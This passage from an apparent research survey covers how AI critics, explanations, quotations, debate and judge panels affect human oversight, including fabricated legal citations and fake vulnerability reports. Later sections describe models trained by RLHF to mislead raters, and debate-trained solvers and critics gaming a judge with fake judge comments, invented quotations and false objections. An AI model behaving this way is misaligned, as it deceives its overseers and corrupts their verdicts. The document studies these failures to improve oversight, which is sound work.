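| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly lower |
| The same, plus the assistant's confidence | 84% | Significantly lower |
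| A case for each verdict | No significant change | No significant change |

Reasoning and verdicts together helped workers most when the assistant was right and harmed them most when it was wrong, so they did not significantly improve accuracy overall. Only search results with quotations significantly improved accuracy, raising it to 73.3%. Several on-screen warnings that the assistant's summary could be misleading did not prevent over-reliance.

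The quotations may have been harmless because many of them were good. An assistant can draw the wrong conclusion from the right web page, and Jain and colleagues classified each case by the assistant's verdict, not by the quality of its quotations. Their result supports hiding a doubtful conclusion from the judge, but it doesn't show that people can resist a misleading quotation. The figures also combine false objections to accurate sentences with false reassurance about inaccurate ones.

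The case for each verdict was a simple form of debate without replies. It neither helped nor harmed, perhaps because workers ignored it. It was twice as long as any other form of help, and the researchers had not trained the assistant to argue both sides.

For sentences where the assistant was more confident, and so more often right, some of the fuller forms of help worked better than quotations. A developer whose critic is nearly always right may therefore lose accuracy by hiding its reasoning. The researchers got their best result by accepting the assistant's verdict where it was confident and using the majority verdict of workers with quotations for the other sentences. This gave 91.3% accuracy across all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone.

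The benefit of quotations disappeared as workers gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of workers, those without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 difficult sentences, quotations no longer made a significant difference. Workers who saw everything, including the verdicts and confidence, did worse than those who worked alone. A protocol that helps new raters may therefore need retesting once they have some practice.

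### Passages without an explanation

Passages can also make people too suspicious. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, asked 162 people to check an AI's answers to questions about three articles on wildlife conservation. Some questions needed a short answer, such as the location of a study, and others needed a list or a summary. The researchers made about 30% of the answers wrong.

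One group could open the whole article. Another saw only the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer. The remaining participants saw only an explanation by a second AI, which was told to justify the answer but sometimes disagreed when the answer was wrong. The last two rows of the table are approximate, calculated from the published acceptance and accuracy rates.

| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
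|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct verdict | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

People who read explanations accepted most of the wrong answers. They still had an overall accuracy of 81%, not significantly below the 86% accuracy of people who had the whole article, because they rejected very few right answers.

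People who saw three paragraphs caught the most wrong answers, but they also rejected about one right answer in six, which is under-reliance. Irons and colleagues suggest that people tended to reject an answer when the paragraphs did not contain enough to confirm it. If so, a gap in the evidence had much the same effect as a false objection.

People given three paragraphs and people given the whole article differed little on short answers. On lists and summaries, which often draw on several parts of an article, those with three paragraphs accepted fewer answers. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and a better search might have found more useful paragraphs. Still, a review tool that shows excerpts should let the judge open the full document.

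Explanations may be less dangerous when the judge can easily see the evidence behind them. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people considered eight claims that an AI had called true or false. The AI was wrong about half of them. Everyone could open two evidence documents in the same window. Some also read an explanation of the AI's verdict, others an explanation of its uncertainty, and the rest saw only the verdict and a confidence figure. Everyone then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or ask for more research.

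When the AI was wrong, people used its verdict 39% of the time with an explanation of the verdict, 32% with an explanation of the uncertainty, and 36% with neither. These differences were not statistically significant, so the explanations did not noticeably increase over-reliance.

The explanations did less harm in Warren and colleagues' experiment than in the Australian one, perhaps because people had access to the evidence. In the Australian experiment, people who read the explanations could not open the article. But Warren and colleagues gave everyone the evidence, so they could not compare these people with a group that lacked it. Their explanations also quoted the documents, and people who felt unsure could ask for more research instead of deciding whether a claim was true.

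### Missing context and flaws without a location

Participants in Warren and colleagues' study often noticed when an explanation did not match the documents, but the researchers warn that selective quotation may be harder to spot in longer or more complex documents. In Khan and colleagues' study, debaters could show only verified quotations, but judges still made mistakes when nobody quoted the passage that mattered.

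A developer can reduce this risk by not relying on the critic alone to choose the evidence. In the online shop, the review tool could automatically display every line that uses the list of prices, including line 2. A defender could also choose passages to show the judge. Neither method guarantees that the decisive passage will appear, since the check might be in another file under a different name.

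Some true objections can't be supported by quoting a passage. If a critic complains that a long report never mentions costs, the judge has to read the whole report to confirm it. A false complaint of this kind is easier to expose, because a defender can quote one sentence about costs. Other objections, such as the warning about heavy load, take a lot of work to test.

A strict evidence requirement therefore makes the judge ignore some real flaws. Suppose the invented critic, reviewing the same 100 answers, can support 12 of its 16 true objections with tests. It can also support 1 of its 20 false objections, using a test that expects the wrong result. A judge who acts only on objections with tests accepts 8 flawed answers and rejects 1 good one, making 9 errors. A judge without the critic makes 14. But if the critic could test only 5 of its true objections, the judge would accept 15 flawed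 answers and still reject the good one, making 16 errors.

The requirement suits work in which most serious flaws can be tested with little effort. For other work, the tool could show untested objections separately and prompt the judge to investigate the most serious ones before deciding.

### Court citations that nobody looked up

Evidence protects judges only if they check it. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people opened links to an AI's sources only 10% to 28% of the time. In their own experiment, where the documents were one click away, 83% of people given no explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those given one. The explanations seem to have made some people feel they had read enough.

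A legal citation is meant to be easy to check, since anyone with a legal database can look up the case. In the Georgia divorce case *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), a woman asked a trial court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before giving notice through a publication. The court refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer had cited both in an earlier filing and appears to have drafted the order.

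*The Volokh Conspiracy* (2025), a legal blog, notes that judges in many American state courts commonly rely on lawyers to draft orders. This saves time but lets one side's unchecked evidence become part of the decision.

On appeal, the wife pointed out the invented cases. The husband's lawyer did not respond to this and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 cited cases either did not exist or had nothing to do with the point they were cited for. The appeals court suspected that AI had produced the citations but had no proof. It cancelled the trial court's order, required a new hearing, and fined the lawyer $2,500, the maximum allowed.

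The court imposed the fine under its existing rule against frivolous filings, and quoted an earlier decision that lawyers must ensure the accuracy of what they file. Similar cases have followed. Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026) describes how a trial court used a prosecutor's brief citing non-existent cases when it denied a convicted murderer a new trial. The state's supreme court cancelled that decision and barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months.

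A penalty gives lawyers a reason to check their citations, but a judge who is about to sign an order still has no warning that a citation is bad. A court could have software confirm that every cited case exists before the judge reads the brief. Someone would still have to read the cases, since some of those cited in the husband's brief were real but didn't support his argument.

### Vulnerability reports with invented tests

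A test result is as easy to invent as a citation. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a May 2025 report of a security flaw in curl, a program that billions of devices use to transfer data over the internet. The report included a program said to trigger the flaw and output from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program does as it runs. But curl did not contain the supposedly faulty function, and the debugger output was fake. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, said he had wasted far too much time on the report.

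Searching curl's code for the function's name would have exposed the report as fake within seconds. The debugger output looked real, so reading it could not have done so. A review tool should therefore run the critic's test itself instead of showing the judge a result the critic typed.

Stenberg believed people were sending such reports in the hope of a reward of $500 to $10,000. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after a few reports people stopped admitting it. Banning reporters did not work well either, because they could open new accounts. In January 2026 curl stopped paying for reports. In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, curl now rules out rewards and asks people to explain problems briefly in their own words instead of pasting in long AI-written explanations.

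The *Security bugs* page in the documentation for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, requires each report to include a "reproducer", a set of steps or a program that triggers the problem. If nobody can reproduce an issue, the developers don't treat it as a security bug. In a May patch to this guidance, Tarreau (2026) added that people who use AI should test the reproducer thoroughly, and that a report without a working one is doubtful.

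Invented reports had almost disappeared at curl by October 2026, according to *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026). The end of the rewards may not be the reason, because when someone asked what curl had done to improve the reports, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied that the project had changed nothing and the tools had improved. Many reports now came with good reproducers, but the AI tools often mistook ordinary bugs for security flaws.

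A reproducer can show that a bug is real without showing that it is a security flaw. According to Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Anthropic reported 45 security flaws in curl, with reproducers, after a scan in November. The maintainers agreed that 5 (11%) were security flaws, classified 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that 3 were not bugs at all. So 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem. The maintainers had recently become stricter about what counts as a security flaw, which lowered the 11% figure.

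The remaining report described curl's correct behaviour as a flaw and proposed a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Running a reproducer would probably not have exposed this mistake, because the dispute was about which behaviour was safe, not about what the program did.

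## Prior opinions, independent research and panels of judges

Evidence protects a judge only if the judge weighs it fairly, and a judge who already trusts the critic may not. Developers can try to counter this by asking judges to research the question themselves, to record a verdict before seeing the AI's, or to vote with other judges.

### People who knew the model was usually right

In many debate experiments, a lone AI argues for the wrong answer half the time, so judges have little reason to trust it, while people who use a good model every day have more. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) therefore told participants that the model was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time".

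In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they gave their own answer, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then answered again. When asked the questions directly, GPT-3.5 got exactly three of each person's four right.

Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it. If they had accepted the model's direct answers, they would have been right 75% of the time.

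Half the participants also read the model's argument for each answer before questioning the model. They finished with 73% accuracy, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They trusted the model less. On average, the conversation moved them towards its answer by an amount that would take an undecided person to 74% confidence, compared with 83% for the others. They were also right more often when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. But the probabilities they gave were less accurate overall, because trusting a model that is usually right tends to help.

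Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong. In 40 of those 72, they caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation.

In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues re-examined the transcripts and found that, on factual questions, conversations averaged 4.5 turns when the person ended up right and 5.6 when wrong. They suspect that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations. If the suspicion is correct, the method will stop working once the model knows everything its judges know,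 because the judges never had to recognise a bad argument.

### Research that strengthened wrong beliefs

In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, they stated how likely each answer was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received a list of questions that GPT-4 wrote to guide their research.

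Participants with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Both groups spent about 16 hours per person on research and did no better than someone who accepted every answer without reading it. Another ten people, who researched the questions without any AI, were right 73% of the time. That group is too small for a precise comparison, but two of its members did better than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers.

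Independent research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This also happened in the second wave of the study, in which participants earned an extra $15 for each right answer.

The researchers attribute this to *confirmation bias*, people's tendency to look for, favour and remember information that supports what they already believe. The published version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), includes participants' explanations of their verdicts when they had grown more confident in a wrong answer. One found nothing that "specifically disputed" the AI's answer and concluded that it must be correct. Another followed the AI's list of questions and found that the results matched its answer.

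A judge who researches an answer and finds no contradiction should become somewhat more confident in it. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 75 of them right, and a judge's research exposes 10 of the 25 wrong ones. Of the remaining 90 answers, 75 are right, so a sensible judge would raise their confidence in each from 75% to 83%. But the judge would have no confidence in the 10 exposed answers, so the judge's average confidence in the 25 wrong answers would fall from 75% to 50%. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose, which suggests that they read too much into finding no contradiction or overlooked contrary evidence.

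This is not conclusive, because GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of the questions, and the material online may have been unusually misleading for those. GPT-4's lists of suggested questions for these 12 were also poor, as experts judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. To isolate confirmation bias, researchers could show the right answer to some people and the wrong one to others, then compare what each group searched for.

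The online shop's reviewer could make the same mistake by searching the web for "division by zero". The reviewer would find many pages confirming that it causes crashes, but would find the same pages whether the objection was true or false.

Hiding the critic's verdict during the research may not be enough. Recchia and colleagues warn of an "implicit consultancy effect", in which judges are biased by what they expect the model to conclude. For example, a reviewer who knows that the critic comments only when it finds a fault can guess its verdict just from knowing that it commented.

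### Deciding before seeing the AI's verdict

A judge who sees the AI's verdict before forming their own may give it too much weight. Asking judges to commit to a verdict first is meant to prevent this.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with 150 people in Spain. Each read three criminal cases in which the witness statements pointed towards guilt or innocence, and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI gave the right assessment in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. Some participants judged each case before seeing the AI's assessment, and others judged it afterwards.

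In the third case, 66% of those who judged first chose the rating that the statements supported, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the AI's wrong assessment. The people who had judged first then saw the assessment too, and could confirm or change their rating. The share of them who gave the right rating fell to 43%. In the other group it was 34% at the same step, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

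Of the 74 people who had judged first, only 10 ended up agreeing with the AI's wrong assessment, and 32, by subtraction, chose "medium". Similarly, a judge who meets a confident false objection may become less sure of a correct verdict without accepting the objection.

When the AI was right, 63% of those who saw its assessment first judged both cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged alone. This gap may overstate how much accuracy people lose by committing to a verdict before seeing the AI's assessment, because the 35% is based on verdicts they had not yet had a chance to revise with the AI's help.

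Professionals may hold on to their first verdicts more firmly. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment immediately, and eight saw it only after recording a provisional diagnosis. The table shows their accuracy on the findings that experts were least likely to disagree about.

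| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's assessment immediately | 96% | 62% |
| Made a provisional diagnosis first | 94% | 66% |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance. Taken at face value, committing first gains four correct verdicts in every 100 cases where the AI is wrong and loses two in every 100 where it is right, so it would improve accuracy overall only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. That is true of the invented critic, whose objections are false 56% of the time, but not of a critic whose objections are false 10% of the time.

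The radiologists who committed first changed their minds in only 5% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. They also found the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Committing first seems to have made them harder to influence, whether the advice was good or bad, but it did not noticeably lengthen the task.

Giving a first verdict does little to protect judges who are unsure of it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved puzzles before seeing an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they switched to its answer 82% of the time if they had been least confident in their own, and 36% of the time if they had been most confident. A review tool could ask judges for their confidence along with their first verdict, and send the verdict to a second reviewer if an unsure judge reverses it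 after reading an objection.

Other studies broadly favour committing first, with reservations. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested several ways of making people think before accepting AI advice, including deciding first. Together these reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but they mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. According to *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), users gave the lowest ratings to the methods that worked best. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnoses both as a first opinion and as a second one. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a study of face matching, calls the evidence for deciding first preliminary.

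### Debates that corrected wrong beliefs

A judge's first verdict protects them only if it is right. In five experiments with a total of 507 people, Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can correct people who start with a wrong belief. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules.

Participants first chose between two general statements, such as whether humans have developed supersonic aircraft. The researchers kept the numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs roughly equal, removing some responses at random where necessary. Participants then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. One pair concerned American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an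 existing market. The false one was that the government paid for research and then decided such flights weren't viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably choose the false statement.

Next, some participants read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, while others questioned a single copy that argued for an assigned statement. Both groups then judged the specific statements again.

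| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Average confidence before and after | 58, then 68 | 57, then 73 |

The two groups' final accuracy differs by nine percentage points, which could be chance in groups of this size. The third row is stronger evidence. Of the people who had been right, 44% abandoned their verdict under consultancy, compared with 11% under debate. People corrected wrong verdicts at similar rates under both protocols. Rahman and colleagues' debates about COVID-19 likewise helped mainly by keeping judges from abandoning right verdicts.

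Debate helped people who held wrong general beliefs, but most of their answers were still wrong. Their accuracy on the specific statements rose from 20% to 44%, while accuracy among people with correct general beliefs rose from 62% to 70%.

In a separate experiment, 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same general topic. They were right 58% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. So a programmer who learns from a debate why one objection is false may still believe a similar objection about another file.

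Consultancy raised confidence more than debate did but did not improve accuracy. After a debate, however, more confident verdicts were right more often. Carro and colleagues combined the people in the table who had read a debate with those in another experiment who gave a verdict after reading one. Overall, 61% of these verdicts were right, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85. Only 28% of the verdicts were that confident. A developer could use the confident verdicts and get more help with the others, though a quarter of the confident ones would still be wrong.

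### What a vote can correct

Carro and colleagues also put participants who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted before and after the debate. Under majority voting, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. When each vote counted in proportion to the person's stated confidence, so that one judge with a confidence of 90 would outvote two with confidences of 30 and 40, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

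Most of this gain came from the debate rather than the vote. According to a calculation from the published figures, about 59% of individuals in the three experiments that supplied the voters were right after the debate. Voting therefore added about four percentage points, and weighting the votes added about three more. Those three points represent only two of the 72 groups, so the advantage of weighting is uncertain.

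Voting helps because judges who make different mistakes can outvote each other. Suppose each of three judges is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, meaning that one judge's error makes another's no more likely. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

The panel is wrong about 22% of the time, compared with 30% for one judge. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem, by which the majority vote of independent judges becomes more accurate as the panel grows, if each judge is right more than half the time.

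Now suppose that 20% of the cases contain a misleading argument that fools every judge. In the other 80%, each judge is independently right 87.5% of the time, so each is still right 70% of the time overall. The table shows how often the majority is wrong.

| Number of judges | All errors independent | Some errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 22% | 23% | 30% |
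| 7 | 13% | 20.5% | 30% |

In the middle column, adding judges removes nearly all the independent errors, but the error rate can never fall below 20%, because every judge makes the same mistake in that 20% of cases. If the judges share all their errors, adding a second and third judge doesn't lower the error rate.

Voting can also make a persuasive false objection more harmful. If three reviewers judge independently, an objection that would fool 20% of reviewers will fool a majority of the panel only about 10% of the time, but one that would fool 60% will fool a majority about 65% of the time. A panel can therefore be more accurate than one reviewer overall and still do worse on the most convincing false objections. Similarly, voting before the debate did not help in Carro and colleagues' experiment, because slightly fewer than half the individuals were right at that stage.

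A team could keep reviewers from sharing one critic's errors by having one reviewer judge the code before reading the critic's comments, or by giving each reviewer a critic built on a different model. If the team uses different critics, it would need to measure how often they raise the same false objection.

### Discussion after the debate

Discussion among judges did not improve accuracy in one of Carro and colleagues' experiments, although it can let judges share evidence that a vote would leave out. People who had read a debate discussed it in small online groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63% before and 62% after, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another experiment, each person discussed the debate with two AI models, one arguing for each statement. Accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, which was not a significant change.

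The mock juries in Salerno and colleagues' experiment gained more from discussion after lawyers exposed the flaws in a study. Perhaps discussion helps when some members have noticed a decisive fact and can explain it to the rest. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, everyone had read the same short debate and nobody could look anything up, so members had less to teach each other.

The team also ran panels of AI judges, instructing some to hold the true general belief and others the false one. One side always had one more judge than the other. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority.

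When judges were in the minority on a panel, those who held the true general belief gave up right answers more often than those who held the false belief gave up wrong ones. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models.

| Panel | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three judges, one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven judges, one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
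| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The difference between one-model and mixed panels was statistically significant only with seven judges. In the one-model panels of three, minority judges with the true belief gave way more often than those with the false one, even though they were more confident.

Requiring panels of three copies of one model to agree lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. Nearly all of the drop occurred in panels where most judges had started with the true belief. Their accuracy fell from 93% to 82%. A panel that has to agree on whether an objection is true could likewise abandon a correct majority verdict during discussion. To avoid this, a developer could record the judges' independent votes before any discussion.

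Discussion did raise the accuracy of the mixed panels of seven, from 58% to 64%. Mixing models may have made the judges' errors less alike, and some researchers also expect varied juries to be harder for a dishonest debater to exploit. But the judges in these panels also had different personas, with assigned religions, political affiliations and other traits, so the experiment can't separate the effect of mixing models from the effect of the personas.

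## What happens when models are trained on misled verdicts

A misled verdict normally spoils one decision, but when a developer uses it as training data, it also affects the critic's later behavior. In RLHF, a false objection that raters believe earns as much reward as a true one.

### How false objections spread in training

Suppose a developer is training the critic that reviewed the online shop's code:

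1. The critic writes several reviews of the correct code. Most find no fault, but one warns that an empty order will cause a crash.
2. A rater believes the warning and prefers that review.
3. The developer fits a reward model to many such preferences, and it learns to give high scores to specific warnings of this kind.
4. Training makes the critic write high-scoring reviews more often.
5. In the next round, raters see more of the warnings that convinced people and fewer of the ones that didn't.

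In a hypothetical example, 90% of the critic's reviews of correct code initially find no fault, 5% raise a clumsy false objection and 5% raise a convincing one. Raters approve 70% of the reviews that find no fault, 40% of the clumsy objections and 80% of the convincing ones. Convincing objections get the most approval because a specific warning looks more useful than a report of no problems. Each round of training then makes each kind of review more or less common in proportion to its approval rate.

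| Rounds of training | No fault found | Clumsy false objection | Convincing false objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 90% | 0.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 83% | under 0.1% | 17% |
| 20 | 55% | 0% | 45% |
| 30 | 25% | 0% | 75% |

After five rounds, false objections are as common as they were at the start, but nearly all of them are now convincing. A developer who only counted them would not notice the change.

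Real training is more complicated, and developers usually limit how much it can change a model. Still, the direction of the change depends on whether raters approve convincing false objections more often than honest reviews. If raters approved only 60% of the convincing false objections, honest reviews would score better and training would gradually remove the false objections.

Researchers call it *judge hacking* when a model wins approval by exploiting weaknesses in judgment instead of being right. This can happen without intent, because a critic that misreads code by mistake will still learn to repeat the misreadings that raters reward.

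### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. The models answered questions instead of criticising answers, so the experiment concerns false reassurance, in which people accept wrong answers as correct. The models were small and are now old.

One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. The researchers trained it separately with two rewards, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. Another model wrote programs. People then judged the models' work from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, which they could run.

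| Task and reward | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after training | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0%, then 65.1% | 42.9%, then 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7%, then 70.2% | 40.8%, then 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6%, then 47.9% | 31.3%, then 45.7% |

Approval of wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first row and 18.3 in the last, but the models barely improved at the tasks. People spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and ran slightly more tests on them, so less careful checking does not explain the rise.

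The researchers designed the programming reward to imitate a hurried rater. People in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests. After training, its wrong programs could pass every test a rater wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. In one case, such a program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% but was easier to recognize as wrong. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, which made raters depend more on their tests.

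On the reading questions, the untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model contradicted itself less and invented more believable evidence, including statistics. In Si and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, contradictions were the main clue that helped people resist a wrong explanation. Training can therefore remove the signs people use to spot mistakes.

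Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. These models answered more questions correctly, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training itself, caused the problem. The problem may be hard to detect after training. A detector based on a model's internal activity was almost perfect at spotting a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the models trained with the flawed reward.

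*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found that methods that made chatbots more politically persuasive, including training, also tended to make their claims less accurate. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reported that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. These studies measured changes in people's opinions and donations, so they don't show how often a rater would believe a false objection, but they suggest that a critic trained to persuade could become very good at it.

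*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when people struggle to check the results of research tasks, "human approval does not indicate correctness". It describes two alternatives to training directly on that approval. Developers can train a model on tasks that are easier to check and rely on what it learns to carry over to harder ones, or they can improve the reward, for example by training with an opponent.

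### Training with an opponent

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human rater, so no people gave verdicts in this experiment. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged a stronger model's solutions to competition-style mathematics problems and did not change during training.

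The researchers compared three protocols. In each, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right.

| Protocol | What the judge read |
|---|---|
| One speaker | The problem and the solution |
| With a critic | The same, plus a short critique |
| With a critic and a rebuttal | The same, plus the solver's short reply |

One model played both the solver and the critic, and training improved it in both roles. For each solution, the judge gave eight separate verdicts. If the judge accepted the solution in six of them, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

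They tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one who can't tell right answers from wrong ones. This is more informative than accuracy when most answers are right. If a solver is right 75% of the time, a judge who accepts every answer is 75% accurate but can't tell the right ones from the wrong ones.

With one speaker, the judge became steadily worse during training at telling right answers from wrong ones. The solver's reward kept rising, but its accuracy rose at first and then fell. The solver had learned to use authoritative language, claim that problems were flawed, and insert fake comments from the judge. These fake comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's own responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

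With a critic, the judge's performance stayed stable for much longer, and the solver kept its gains. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded right answers directly. The critic's two-point advantage is small, but it may matter more that accuracy didn't collapse, because a developer without known answers can't tell when to stop training.

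The critic had to train alongside the solver. When Kenton and colleagues used critics that did not learn, or allowed debates to end in a draw, the results were no better than with one speaker.

### What the critic learned

The critic's behaviour was less encouraging. Early in training, it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. Sometimes it pointed out steps the solver had skipped, and at other times it complained about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether a number had to be real.

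Instructions did not prevent this. One version of the critic was told to confirm correct solutions and criticise only serious flaws, while another was told to make the strongest case against every solution. Both ended up behaving the same way because of how the reward works. If the critic concedes that a solution is right and all eight verdicts accept it, the critic earns nothing. A false objection that sways two of the eight earns 0.25.

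Critiques also had a word limit, which ranged from 50 to 150 words. In early experiments without a limit, the critic wrote at length, won almost every debate and caused the solver's accuracy to collapse. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake.

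To test a weaker judge, the researchers stopped it from reasoning before it answered and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. It could then rarely solve the problems itself. The critic turned to bluffing, which easily swayed the judge. The critic invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and added bold type and capital letters.

This weaker judge's performance held up best with a critic and a rebuttal, next best with a critic alone, and worst with one speaker. With the rebuttal, the solver became nearly as accurate as it had with the normal judge and a critic. The judge also focused more on the mathematics, even though the solver's rebuttals had become as emphatic as the critic's attacks. A rebuttal didn't help the normal judge, so it seems to matter most when the judge can't check the objection on its own.

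In a blog post about the experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney. They explain that it may lie because the developer keeps only the solver's first answer. The critic's job is to make the solver's work hold up under attack.

The experiment supports using an opponent to train a better solver. A developer who wants a critic to help people has a different goal, and the experiment shows how this training can make a critic worse at that. If the team used this critic to review code, reviewers would get a model that had learned to attack nearly everything, including correct work.

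The researchers rewarded one critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whether that meant defending a solution or attacking it, but it improved only slowly. Another version, trained only to classify solutions as right or wrong, learned to do so accurately. The model could therefore learn which solutions were right without learning to persuade the judge.

Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic increasingly misled the judge with false objections. They suspect the results differed because Wells and colleagues' models had little left to learn on easier problems. Nobody has established which result is more typical, and results could be worse than either on tasks without a clear right answer.

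### Flaws that neither side can find

In both experiments, an opponent could often expose a mistake in a short solution, but longer arguments create a problem that better rebuttals may not solve. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates that people held at OpenAI in 2019 about tricky physics questions, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside melts. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, but free-form debates didn't work reliably even when capable judges spent about an hour on them.

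Dishonest debaters avoided questions and steered attention away from the weak parts of their arguments. The team responded by making each debate narrow to one disputed claim. When dishonest debaters then claimed their earlier statements had meant something else, the team let opponents question a copy of the debater from the moment it made the statement.

Neither change solved the problem of the *obfuscated argument*, a long argument that contains a mistake neither side can locate. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors. Suppose a dishonest AI claims that the number is prime because it has no factors below some value X and none above X. Its honest opponent knows that one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without finding the factors. Splitting the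 ranges further doesn't help. In the debate about counting primes up to 100, by contrast, the honest AI could always tell which half contained the mistake.

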